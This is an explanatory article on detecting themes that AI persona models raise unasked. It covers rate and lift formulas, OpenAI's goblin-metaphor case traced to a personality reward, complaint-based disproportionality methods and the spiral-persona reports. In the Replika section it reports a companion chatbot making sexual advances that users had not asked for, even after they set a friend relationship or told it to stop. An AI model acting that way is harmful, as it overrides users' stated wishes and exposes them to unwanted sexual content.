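# How to detect themes that an AI character keeps raising unasked

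## What counts as an unrequested recurring theme

A persona model is a language model trained or instructed to speak as a particular character or in a particular personality. Some persona models keep returning to one subject, image or name whatever the conversation is about. Mentions of ships are expected from a cooking assistant with a pirate's voice, but they need an explanation if they turn up in a cheerful tax assistant's answers to thousands of different people. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-known case, goblin metaphors in ChatGPT, to the training of a single personality setting.

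A fixation is a theme that a persona model raises unasked, across unrelated users and subjects, more often than a fair comparison would predict. Whether a fixation exists and where it comes from are separate questions, and evidence on one often has little bearing on the other. For example, counting mentions of ships in a tax assistant's answers can establish that it has a fixation without showing the cause. A training file full of sailing stories could be the cause of such a fixation, but the assistant may not mention ships unusually often at all.

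### Where people meet persona models

The mildest kind of AI character is a personality setting in a general assistant. ChatGPT users can keep the Default style or pick Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. According to OpenAI's help page, the choice affects style and tone but not abilities or safety rules, and it should not change code or email drafts. The page shows the same questions answered in every style. On photosynthesis, the Efficient sample begins with light energy converting carbon dioxide and water, and the Quirky one with "the quiet alchemy plants perform". To make a comparison, an auditor needs sets of answers like these, in which the question stays the same and the personality varies.

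In companion and role-play apps, the character is the product. On Character.AI, users build characters for one another to talk to. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) studied the greetings, or opening messages, of 2.1 million characters by about a million creators. A creator can also write a short description, a long description of up to 500 characters of text and a definition of up to 32,000. Only 33% of the chatbots had a long description, and 4% had a definition. For a typical character, then, an auditor has little more than a greeting and a short description to check when deciding whether the creator asked for a theme.

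Game narrators are the third kind. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure, a model writes the story around the player's moves. The game offers several models with deliberately different leanings. Wayfarer Small 2 favours combat, injury and harsh consequences, whereas Hearthfire suits scenes such as rain on bookshop windows and late-night talk in diners. Two options switch at random between models that the company does not disclose, so a player who keeps seeing the same image in the story with either option cannot tell which model wrote it.

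*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's plain-language version, *persona selection model*, describes the user as talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". If that is right, even a chatbot with no special setting speaks as a character, so an auditor has no persona-free voice to use as a baseline. The auditor can only compare one persona with another, or with the raw model from which developers made both.

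### How a model acquires a character

The base model is trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that it has no default personality and imitates the author of whatever text it receives. Developers then shape it with instructions, further training or both. Training traits, values and manner into the model itself is called character training. It uses the ordinary training algorithms, aimed at manner. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes it as largely unexplored in public literature as of mid-2026.

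A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, including any character description, that the model receives before the user's first message. The original ChatGPT's system prompt opened by introducing "Assistant" as a large language model. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT" in January 2023, which gave the character a name. A system prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers inside it. An operator can delete a sentence from the prompt and see at once whether a theme goes away.

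Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it learns to imitate example responses. For each example, training raises the probability of each successive piece of the response, given the prompt and the pieces before it. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage shapes how a model responds, including what persona it adopts. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) used 2.15 million question-and-response pairs for this stage when they put an open model with 7 billion weights through a realistic sequence of training stages. The model learns to imitate whatever imagery the example responses contain, whether or not anybody meant to teach it.

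Preference training works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Developers use it because tone and creativity are hard to pin down as a single correct response, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The common version, direct preference optimisation, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one and uses a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the trained model drifts from it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this method to build 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a mathematical one. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A teacher model with these statements in its system prompt wrote the better responses, and the model in training wrote the worse ones without them. Because the label "better" applies to the whole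 response, if the teacher also often mentioned rivers, the pair would not distinguish that habit from the trait the researchers wanted.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict people's preferences. One widely used algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues applied to 170,000 prompts, samples a group of responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. If responses containing a particular image score slightly higher than those without it across many prompts, the image can become common even though no human-written example contains it.

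### Three tests and two formulas

A theme counts as a fixation only if nobody asked for it, it appears more often than in a matched baseline, and it recurs across unrelated users and subjects.

"Nobody" covers the user, the character description and the platform's instructions. A response is uninvited, with respect to a theme, if none of the three called for that theme. The unrequested rate is then a share of uninvited responses only:

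**unrequested rate = uninvited responses containing the theme ÷ all uninvited responses**

The baseline is the rate of the same theme in a matched comparison, such as another persona or an earlier version of the model given the same prompts. Dividing one by the other gives the lift:

**lift = unrequested rate ÷ baseline**

In an invented example, a developer samples 10,000 responses from a cheerful bookkeeping assistant after complaints that it keeps mentioning the sea. In 2,000 of them, something invited the subject, such as a user running a fishing business or wanting to claim for a ferry ticket. Of the other 8,000, 240 mention the sea, an unrequested rate of 3%. Another persona mentions it in 24 of its 8,000 responses to the same prompts, or 0.3%, so the lift (the ratio of the two rates) is 10.

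Leaving out the invited responses makes a large difference to the ratio. If 1,000 of those 2,000 responses appropriately mention the sea under each persona, a search of all 10,000 would find 1,240 mentions for the assistant and 1,024 for its comparison. The ratio would be only 1.2, and the developer might well stop investigating.

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure, "contextually unwarranted incidence". It also counts only the responses in which a pattern is out of place, but divides by all eligible responses. For the bookkeeping assistant that gives 240 in 10,000, or 2.4%. The drawback is that this figure depends on the mix of users. If the ferry season raises the invited responses from 2,000 to 4,000 of the 10,000, the figure drops to 1.8% with no change in the assistant's behaviour, whereas the unrequested rate stays at 3%.

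The lift becomes erratic when the baseline is tiny. If the other persona had mentioned the sea twice instead of 24 times, the lift would be 120, and if it had never mentioned the sea, the lift would be undefined. A developer should report both rates next to the lift.

Neither formula covers recurrence. If 200 of the 240 mentions came from five accounts, the more likely cause would be something in those accounts, perhaps a saved note about a houseboat that the developer's filter had missed. If all 240 came in answers about holiday budgets, the assistant would just be associating holidays with beaches. Evidence of a fixation would have to include mentions spread across many accounts and across unrelated topics such as payroll, invoices and pensions.

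The choice of baseline can determine whether a theme looks unusually frequent. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by four different developers, using bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent per million words as in contemporary English novels. Yet the models differed little from one another, so an auditor who used one as the baseline for another could easily have found a lift near 1 and missed the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno treat the pattern as mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few outputs where many would do. Because every prompt asked for a story, these results don't show whether the pattern is also a fixation. Testing for that would require checking whether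 lighthouses also appear in unrelated tasks, such as advice about invoices.

### Habits that resemble a fixation

Some recurring themes are requested. A player who chooses Wayfarer Small 2 has chosen violence, and the written brief for the mathematical persona of Maiya and colleagues includes friendly maths analogies. Their poetic persona is harder to judge. Its brief calls for metaphors and rhyme but doesn't mention rivers, and when a user asked where to buy steroids, the reply included an image of rivers carving stone. Whether the rivers count as unrequested depends on how broadly the auditor reads the brief. The narrow reading seems better, because a general instruction to use metaphors should not excuse the same metaphor every time. But an instruction can also invite a theme without naming it. AI Dungeon advises players who want less conflict from Wayfarer Small 2 to delete the words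 "dungeon master" from their instructions, because that phrase alone makes the model more likely to create trouble for them.

A theme may also come from something the user wrote earlier. Each new reply depends on the whole conversation, including the model's own previous replies, so a subject that has come up once is more likely to come up again. AI Dungeon warns players that its model Nova picks up unwanted kinds of description from earlier passages of the story. ChatGPT also uses saved memories and custom instructions alongside the chosen personality. Someone who checks only the user's latest message will therefore classify many invited themes as uninvited.

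A word-for-word loop, where a model keeps repeating the same sentence or stretch of dialogue, is a fault within one reply or conversation. Starting a new conversation usually clears it, whereas a fixation shows up even in first replies to new users. Loops can still distort the figures if an auditor counts mentions, since one stuck reply may contain the word "sea" forty times, which is a good reason for the unrequested rate to count responses instead.

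Flattery also recurs across users and subjects, often unasked, but it is a stance towards the user, whose own plan or opinion supplies the subject matter. Identifying it takes different evidence, because an auditor has to judge whether the praise was deserved, and counting phrases can't show that. Wu and colleagues observe that an assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence, and can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim.

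### When no single word repeats

A verbal tic is a recurring word or phrase with little connection to what the conversation needs. Tics are fairly easy to count by searching for their various spellings. A theme can recur without any repeated word or phrase to search for. The bookkeeping assistant might describe late invoices as a rising tide in one answer, tell a user to drop anchor before the next tax year in another, and wish a third user a safe harbour. A search for "sea" would find none of these phrases, though all three are nautical.

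Linguists call a thread of meaning that runs through a text in different words an isotopy. *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations* (Cavazza, 2025) gives the example of a couplet in which "ship", "masts" and "seas" together carry a theme of navigation. Cavazza had each of five models continue 10,000 very short stories and used another model, GPT-4o, to identify the main thread of every result. Cooking was the main thread 723 times, expressed through about eight words or phrases each time and 1,215 different ones in all. A dictionary of related words would not have helped much in finding these threads. One thread about allergy ran through "itch", "hives" and "Benadryl", and seeing the connection takes knowledge of allergies. On a standard measure of dictionary relatedness, 85% of the threads scored below the threshold for even a weak link.

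A second model can read for the theme itself, as GPT-4o did here, but it makes some errors. When Cavazza first tried it on 36 threads that scholars had already described in print, it gave the same or nearly the same label for 69.4% of them. The texts were difficult, including Shakespeare and the Bible, so everyday chat may be easier. Even so, a miss rate near 30% matters, especially when the misses fall unevenly. For example, a word search for "sea" might catch all 24 of the other persona's mentions of the sea but only 80 of the assistant's 240, because the rest refer to tides and harbours. The measured lift would then fall from 10 to 3.3.

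## OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT

The goblin case ran for about six months, from the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to the testing of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It is the best-documented fixation so far because OpenAI could examine real conversations, its models' responses during training, the scores of those responses, and the training data, none of which outsiders ever see. People still noticed the habit before any routine check detected it. A bad change to a model usually shows up as a falling test score or a jump in some training measurement, but OpenAI said this one "crept in subtly".

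After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, to 2.75 and 1.52 times their earlier levels. These ratios are cruder than a lift because OpenAI appears to have counted every use of the words, including those in answers to people who had asked about goblins, and because it compared two periods of ordinary traffic rather than answers to the same prompts.

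OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, goblin metaphors became more common. A user named pants2 quoted a chat with three mentions of goblins in four messages in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News. One was a warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI's staff had also noticed the increase, and the company started a second analysis.

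### Two thirds of the goblins came from one personality

This time OpenAI looked at which personality setting the mentions of "goblin" came from. Nerdy, one of the options at the time, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly across settings if the model had just picked up an internet trend.

The two percentages give two different ratios:

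**Nerdy's share of goblins ÷ its share of responses = 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 27**

**Nerdy's rate ÷ the rate in all other traffic = (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78**

Nerdy's rate of goblin mentions was about 27 times the average for all responses. That average includes Nerdy's own responses, which raise it. Compared with all other responses, Nerdy's rate was about 78 times as high. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games, so their questions could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain much of a 78-fold difference.

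The Nerdy system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The portion OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. It encourages jokes and odd comparisons, which is why OpenAI thought it "partially explained the quirkiness", but the goblins were still unrequested on a narrow reading of the prompt.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 under each personality. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's chart. The multiples in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

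| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | little change or a slight fall | about 1 or just below |

The settings that ask for more personality had the bigger increases, and the two businesslike ones had none. Nerdy was therefore an extreme case of a trend across most of ChatGPT.

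The chart also makes the November check look less careless. If the percentages are changes in rate and the rise under Default is typical of the traffic outside Nerdy, then Nerdy's rate under GPT-5.2 was only about three times the rate in the rest of the traffic (78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8). With the same 2.5% of responses, it would have produced about 8% of the mentions of goblins. GPT-5.1 came one version earlier, so an analyst who split the traffic by personality in November might have found a modest excess in a small group of users and moved on.

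### From the personality to the reward signal

Because goblin metaphors had become more common with successive releases, OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how the various reward signals had scored many existing pairs of training responses to the same task, where one response contained a creature word and the other did not. Comparing responses to the same task is important because if tasks about games, for example, produced both more goblins and higher scores, the two would appear linked even if the reward had nothing to do with goblins.

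The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without those words. If the words made no difference, the figure should be near 50%.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The number of datasets matters because 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 762 out of 1,000. A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 21 tosses about once in 75 attempts, but essentially never gives at least 762 heads in 1,000.

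The comparison also doesn't show whether the signal rewarded goblins themselves or playfulness in general. Playful responses are more likely to contain goblins, and they may score well because they are playful. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing each "goblin" in high-scoring responses with a plain word such as "problem" and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters little for explaining how the habit grew, because training makes the whole response more likely, including the goblin. It matters more for preventing the next habit, since if the signal rewarded playfulness in general, a similar reward could promote some other image just as well.

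### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but users of other personalities were seeing goblins too. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. As a hypothetical example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 10%, the rate without it might rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is also a tenfold increase even though goblins would still be rare.

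OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model as a whole. This is reasonable, though some other change during the same training could have raised both curves. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) does, however, describe how researchers deliberately trained a goblin habit into a small model.

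The proportional rise is also hard to reconcile with the chart of personalities, where mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 64% under Default. Invited mentions may explain part of the difference. If 98 of every 100 goblin mentions under Default in GPT-5.2 had been in answers to people who wanted goblins, and that number stayed constant, a 33-fold rise in the other two would have increased the total by only 64%. OpenAI's figures do not separate invited mentions from uninvited ones, so this explanation cannot be checked.

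OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have made the goblin mentions more frequent. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured responses mention goblins, so the model starts to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples makes the model even more likely to mention goblins, even where the original reward never applied.

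To check for this, staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI also classed as tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word search alone couldn't have shown this, because distinguishing a frog in a biology answer from one in a metaphor about tax law requires reading the passage. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the examples its own earlier models had written, so the data are consistent with the loop but don't prove that it occurred.

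### Remedies and the return of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If Nerdy's users moved to other settings and saw goblin mentions at the average rate for those settings, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped sharply. But retiring the personality only removed a prompt, so whatever GPT-5.4 had learned about goblins was still in its weights.

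For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training began before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, which is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

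Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that this kind of delay is built into the process. A company commits a data centre to months of training and has little influence over the result once training starts, so it may discover an unwanted habit only at the end. He also blamed pressure to release new models with limited time for testing.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began trying GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI used the Codex prompt to tell the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows it in the same part of the prompt as an instruction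 to the model to match its tone to its personality.

Outsiders found the instruction in files that OpenAI had posted on GitHub, and the company published an explanation within days. The explanation included a command for anyone who wanted the creatures back, which copies the model's standing instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the remaining text. OpenAI offered the command more or less as a joke, but it lets any user run the same request with and without the ban.

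### Doubts about the account

All of OpenAI's figures are relative. A 175% rise could mean going from 4 responses in a million to 11, or from 4 in a hundred to 11, and only the second would bother many people. The shares by personality imply that even if every Nerdy response had contained a goblin, the average rate in the rest of ChatGPT would have been at most about 1.3%, or one response in 78 (assuming OpenAI counted responses and not individual words). pants2 estimated that goblins came up in more than half of conversations. Someone using the Default style would be very unlikely to see that many, so either pants2 had the Nerdy setting on or something else about the account encouraged them.

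It is also unclear when the habit began. OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025 but acknowledges that it may have started earlier. Gizmodo reports that by the end of April 2026 some users had been noticing it for at least a year, which would put the start around April 2025 or earlier, well before GPT-5.1. If those users are right, the Nerdy reward amplified an existing habit, and OpenAI's explanation accounts for the habit's growth better than its origin.

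OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the reward signal favoured creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several guesses made before that account came out. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of the people who rate responses liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey thought the habit came from heavy training on programming problems, because engineers like to talk about "cursed" behaviour in code. On Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that engineers already speak of "gremlins in the machine", meaning that a system has hidden faults. OpenAI's finding fits Alexander's guess best, since both involve a reward with an accidental preference, but it doesn't show that the preference came from human raters. The engineers' slang could explain why goblins and gremlins came so readily to the model.

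*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to get five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, to mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The article, written before OpenAI's post appeared, treated these results as evidence against the idea that feedback training had caused the habit.

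The tests failed because ChatGPT was using goblins as metaphors in explanations, and a one-word answer is too short to include a metaphor. The favourite-word test ranked the three models in the opposite order from OpenAI's usage data, in which goblins became more common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and again in GPT-5.5. The sample of ten answers was also very small. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time.

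LM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, had much better evidence. It plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic, where the models ran without the instruction that OpenAI had added to Codex. This is the only large set of figures that did not come from OpenAI. The figures confirm that the habit existed but provide no evidence about the reward.

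Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a "band aid solution" that left the root cause alone. That is a fair description of the instruction, which OpenAI itself presented as a way to mitigate the problem. But OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, and both of those steps address the cause it had identified. The filter works on particular words, however, so it would miss examples with the same whimsical tone and a different animal.

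*The goblins are the paperclips* raises the worry that OpenAI caught this habit only because it involved a single searchable noun, and that most side effects of a reward will be subtler, such as a shift in how a model frames ambiguous questions or how often it uses its tools. The case supports this. The November check covered goblins and gremlins because one researcher happened to have come across them, and OpenAI found the pigeons and raccoons only after going through the training data. If a reward had made ChatGPT slightly more dismissive of users' worries, there would have been no telltale word to search for.

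There is little evidence about later models. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. OpenAI's September note on two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, covers stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it gives goals and selected before-and-after examples, not an overall rate. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* describes the later GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default than earlier models. A terser style would probably reduce the goblins anyway, since they did not increase under Efficient and Professional even in GPT-5.4. A low count in Astra would therefore not show that the changes to training had worked unless Astra had also been tested with instructions to be playful.

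## What user complaints, forums and reviews can show

People outside a company cannot see its traffic or training data, but they can read what users write about its characters. The goblin inquiry began with complaints about ChatGPT's tone, which OpenAI could check against its own records. An outsider who finds fifty posts about a companion character that keeps bringing up the moon has only the posts as evidence.

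User posts can be good evidence that a character raises a theme, and a detailed post may show that the user did not ask for it. Posts can't reliably show how often the theme occurs, because nobody knows how many other users saw it and wrote nothing, or never saw it.

### Turning posts into data

The auditor first collects posts, using searches broad enough to catch people who describe the same habit in different words. To study verbal tics, Wu and colleagues searched 22 platforms in English and Chinese and kept 28 posts, threads and reviews from 14 sites. Ten of the platforms contributed nothing, in some cases for technical reasons. TikTok's own search returned an error, and Threads returned empty lists. The lack of complaints from TikTok therefore doesn't show that its users were happy with the models. Wu and colleagues also kept favourable accounts, which searches for phrases like "why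 does it keep" alone would miss.

The auditor then needs to identify the product, model version and date for each post, which can be hard. On 25 September 2026, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service at 6 a.m. Beijing time and kept the name, so two complaints from that day could be about different models. In May, a Reddit user reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro kept recycling dialogue over roughly 500 messages of role-play. The model was still a preview then, so the complaint isn't evidence against the version DeepSeek released in August. The auditor should also note which part of the output the user was reading. A thread on the forum V2EX about DeepSeek-R1's repetitive openings concerned the model's visible reasoning, not its answers.

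Next the auditor removes duplicates. Copied text is easy to spot. Replies in one thread are harder to deal with, because people who have just read a complaint are more likely to notice the habit and to describe it in the same words. Wu and colleagues counted three complaints about Grok 4.7 in a single release thread as one source. This rule is sometimes too cautious, because forty people who confirm a habit with their own examples are better evidence than one. Reporting both the number of complaints and the number of separate sources is safer, because it shows readers how much depends on a few busy threads.

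The remaining posts need coding, which means deciding whether each one reports the theme. Ideally two people do this separately from the same written definition and then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

The correction for chance matters because most themes are rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of the posts as mentioning the moon. If they marked posts at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, nearly always because both said no. If they agree on 95%, kappa is 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72, which is respectable but less impressive than 95% sounds.

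The coders also have to decide what kinds of habit to look for. Wu and colleagues sort verbal tics into seven categories: favoured words, stock openings and closings, rhetorical templates, routine praise, canned empathy, local repetition and padding. An auditor looking for fixations needs to add recurring subjects to this list. Goblins would count as a favoured word, but the bookkeeping assistant's tides, anchors and harbours would not clearly fit any of the seven categories.

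The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), which covers reports of drug side effects, treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient might not be able to choose between them. By that rule, the complaints "flirts with me" and "comes on to me" are one theme.

### Unwanted advances from Replika

Replika is a companion app with more than 10 million registered users. Since its launch in 2017, some users have complained that it makes sexual advances. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected English-language reviews of the app from the American Google Play store, dated September 2017 to October 2023, and filtered them in stages.

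| Stage | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| All English reviews | 154,315 |
| Length of 6 to 68 tokens (words or parts of words) | 102,585 |
| Negative tone, according to an automatic classifier | 35,105 |
| Complaint about sexual harassment, according to GPT-3.5 | 1,040 |
| Complaint about sexual harassment, according to human readers | 800 |

Before using GPT-3.5 on the whole set, the researchers tested it on 500 reviews that two people had already coded. The two people agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.994. With GPT-3.5 added as a third coder, a similar measure of agreement was 0.80. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 0.84, but was too expensive.

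Human readers then checked all 1,040 reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged and rejected 240 of them, or 23%. The paper reports no check of the 34,065 reviews that GPT-3.5 had not flagged. If one in a hundred of those was a genuine complaint, the study missed about 340. The trial on 500 reviews was probably too small to estimate how many complaints the model misses, since it contained only about eleven if complaints were as rare there as in the final count.

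The complaints are useful mainly for their details, some of which rule out innocent explanations. In 79 reviews the advances came early, in one case within five minutes of starting the first conversation, which left the user little time to steer the character towards sex. In 85 reviews, users described safety measures that had failed. Some had chosen "friend" or "brother" as their relationship with the Replika character but still received romantic messages. Others had told it to stop or had kept voting down its replies.

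The largest group, 317 reviews, gave too little detail to show what had happened. The researchers probably made this worse by dropping every review longer than 68 tokens to save money, since long reviews are the most likely to describe what the user typed first.

The advances are less clearly a fixation in the strict sense. In 93 reviews, users described what looked like a sales tactic, in which the character flirted or sent a blurred picture and the app then offered a paid subscription. If the company instructed the character to do this, the company had asked for the theme, even though the user had not. Reviewers see only the messages, so they can't tell whether the company gave such instructions.

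The timing is good evidence that the complaints reflected a real change in the app. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, after its data end, but its timeline of events puts it in December 2022. Replika had begun sending selfies around September 2022, including erotic ones from female avatars, and added erotic selfies from male avatars that December. The peak came just before the press took up the story, so press coverage can't have caused it. Complaints fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority intervened and the company restricted erotic role-play. The timing also suggests that part of the rise came from features the company had added on purpose.

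### Comparing complaints as drug regulators do

The Replika study looked at one app, so it had no baseline. Drug regulators can build a baseline from complaints. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators often don't know how many other people took the drug without trouble. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares a side effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. The method works for AI characters too, by comparing a theme's share of the complaints about one character with its share of the complaints about all other characters.

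In an invented example, an auditor has 200 complaints about a detective character on a companion app and 3,000 about all the other characters.

| | Mention the moon | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other characters | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The auditor can calculate two ratios from this table:

**proportional reporting ratio = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 3,000) = 20% ÷ 2% = 10**

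**reporting odds ratio = (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,940) = 12.25**

The first ratio compares shares of complaints. The second compares odds, meaning complaints with the theme divided by complaints without it. The two ratios are close when the theme is rare in both groups. According to slides from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, it used to rely on the first, while the Dutch monitoring centre and the European Union's database, EudraVigilance, use the second. Candore, Monzon and colleagues sort cases for the odds ratio into the same four boxes in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*. The European Medicines Agency points out that the choice between the ratios matters less than the rule for when a result deserves a closer look.

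A common rule requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 1, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian specialists in drug safety. The interval gives a range of ratios that fit the data once chance is taken into account. For the proportional ratio, the auditor works it out on a logarithmic scale:

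**standard error = √(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/3,000) ≈ 0.19**

Multiplying and dividing the ratio of 10 by e^(1.96 × 0.19) gives an interval from about 6.9 to 14.5, so the detective easily passes.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 complaints came from one thread. If the auditor counts that thread once, 11 mentions remain among 171 complaints, or 6.4%, and the ratio falls to about 3.2, a third of its earlier value. The interval is now 1.7 to 6.0, which still passes. The auditor must treat the other characters the same way, because removing duplicates only where the result looks suspicious would introduce bias. If the other characters' 60 mentions shrink to 20 when each thread counts once, the ratio goes back up to about 9.5.

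The proportional ratio has the same form as the lift, but both of its rates are shares of complaints, not of responses, so it can change even when the character's behaviour doesn't. Suppose 100 of the other 160 complaints about the detective were about a crash, and those complaints stop once the developer fixes it. The moon's share of the complaints rises from 20% to 40% and the ratio from 10 to 20, although the detective mentions the moon as often as before.

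A scandal about another character can hide a theme. If a pirate on the same app makes the news for talking about the moon and draws 600 new complaints about it, the comparison group has 660 mentions in 3,600 complaints, or 18.3%, and the detective's ratio drops to 1.1. Regulators call this masking, and the MHRA's slides mention it as an effect of high-profile safety issues. The auditor can correct for it by recalculating the ratio without the pirate's complaints.

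Breaking the complaints down by model version or language could show which users are affected. The European Medicines Agency reports that subgroup analysis finds more true side effects with fewer false alarms in large international databases, but perhaps not in small ones. Most collections of forum posts are small. With six versions and four languages, there would be only about eight complaints about the detective in each combination.

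Testing more themes also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 500 themes, none of them unusually common, should expect up to about a dozen to be flagged by chance. The Italian specialists therefore regard the method as a first screening, after which someone has to read the individual reports. In published drug studies, researchers often skip this step and present a high ratio as if it measured the risk to patients.

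### The spiral personas

In the spring of 2025 a growing number of people posted on Reddit that they had "awakened" their chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes searching by hand through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. The chatbots' messages kept returning to spirals, recursion, consciousness and a flame, often with strings of alchemical symbols. Lopez calls the characters behind them Spiral Personas. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT.

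Because Lopez had noted products and dates, she could compare the cases with OpenAI's releases. She found almost none before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The 28 April release, which was notorious for flattery and which many people blamed, came too late to have started the rise. The 10 April update that let ChatGPT remember past chats also came too late, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand. She therefore mainly suspected an update of 27 March. Dates can rule out causes that came too late, but they can't show whether the rise came from the March update or from something else that happened around then, such as a popular post that other users copied.

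The decline in cases in August is harder to interpret. Lopez thinks it was probably because OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the 7th, but the company brought the model back within days. Either the restored version behaved differently, as many users suspected, or something else contributed to the decline.

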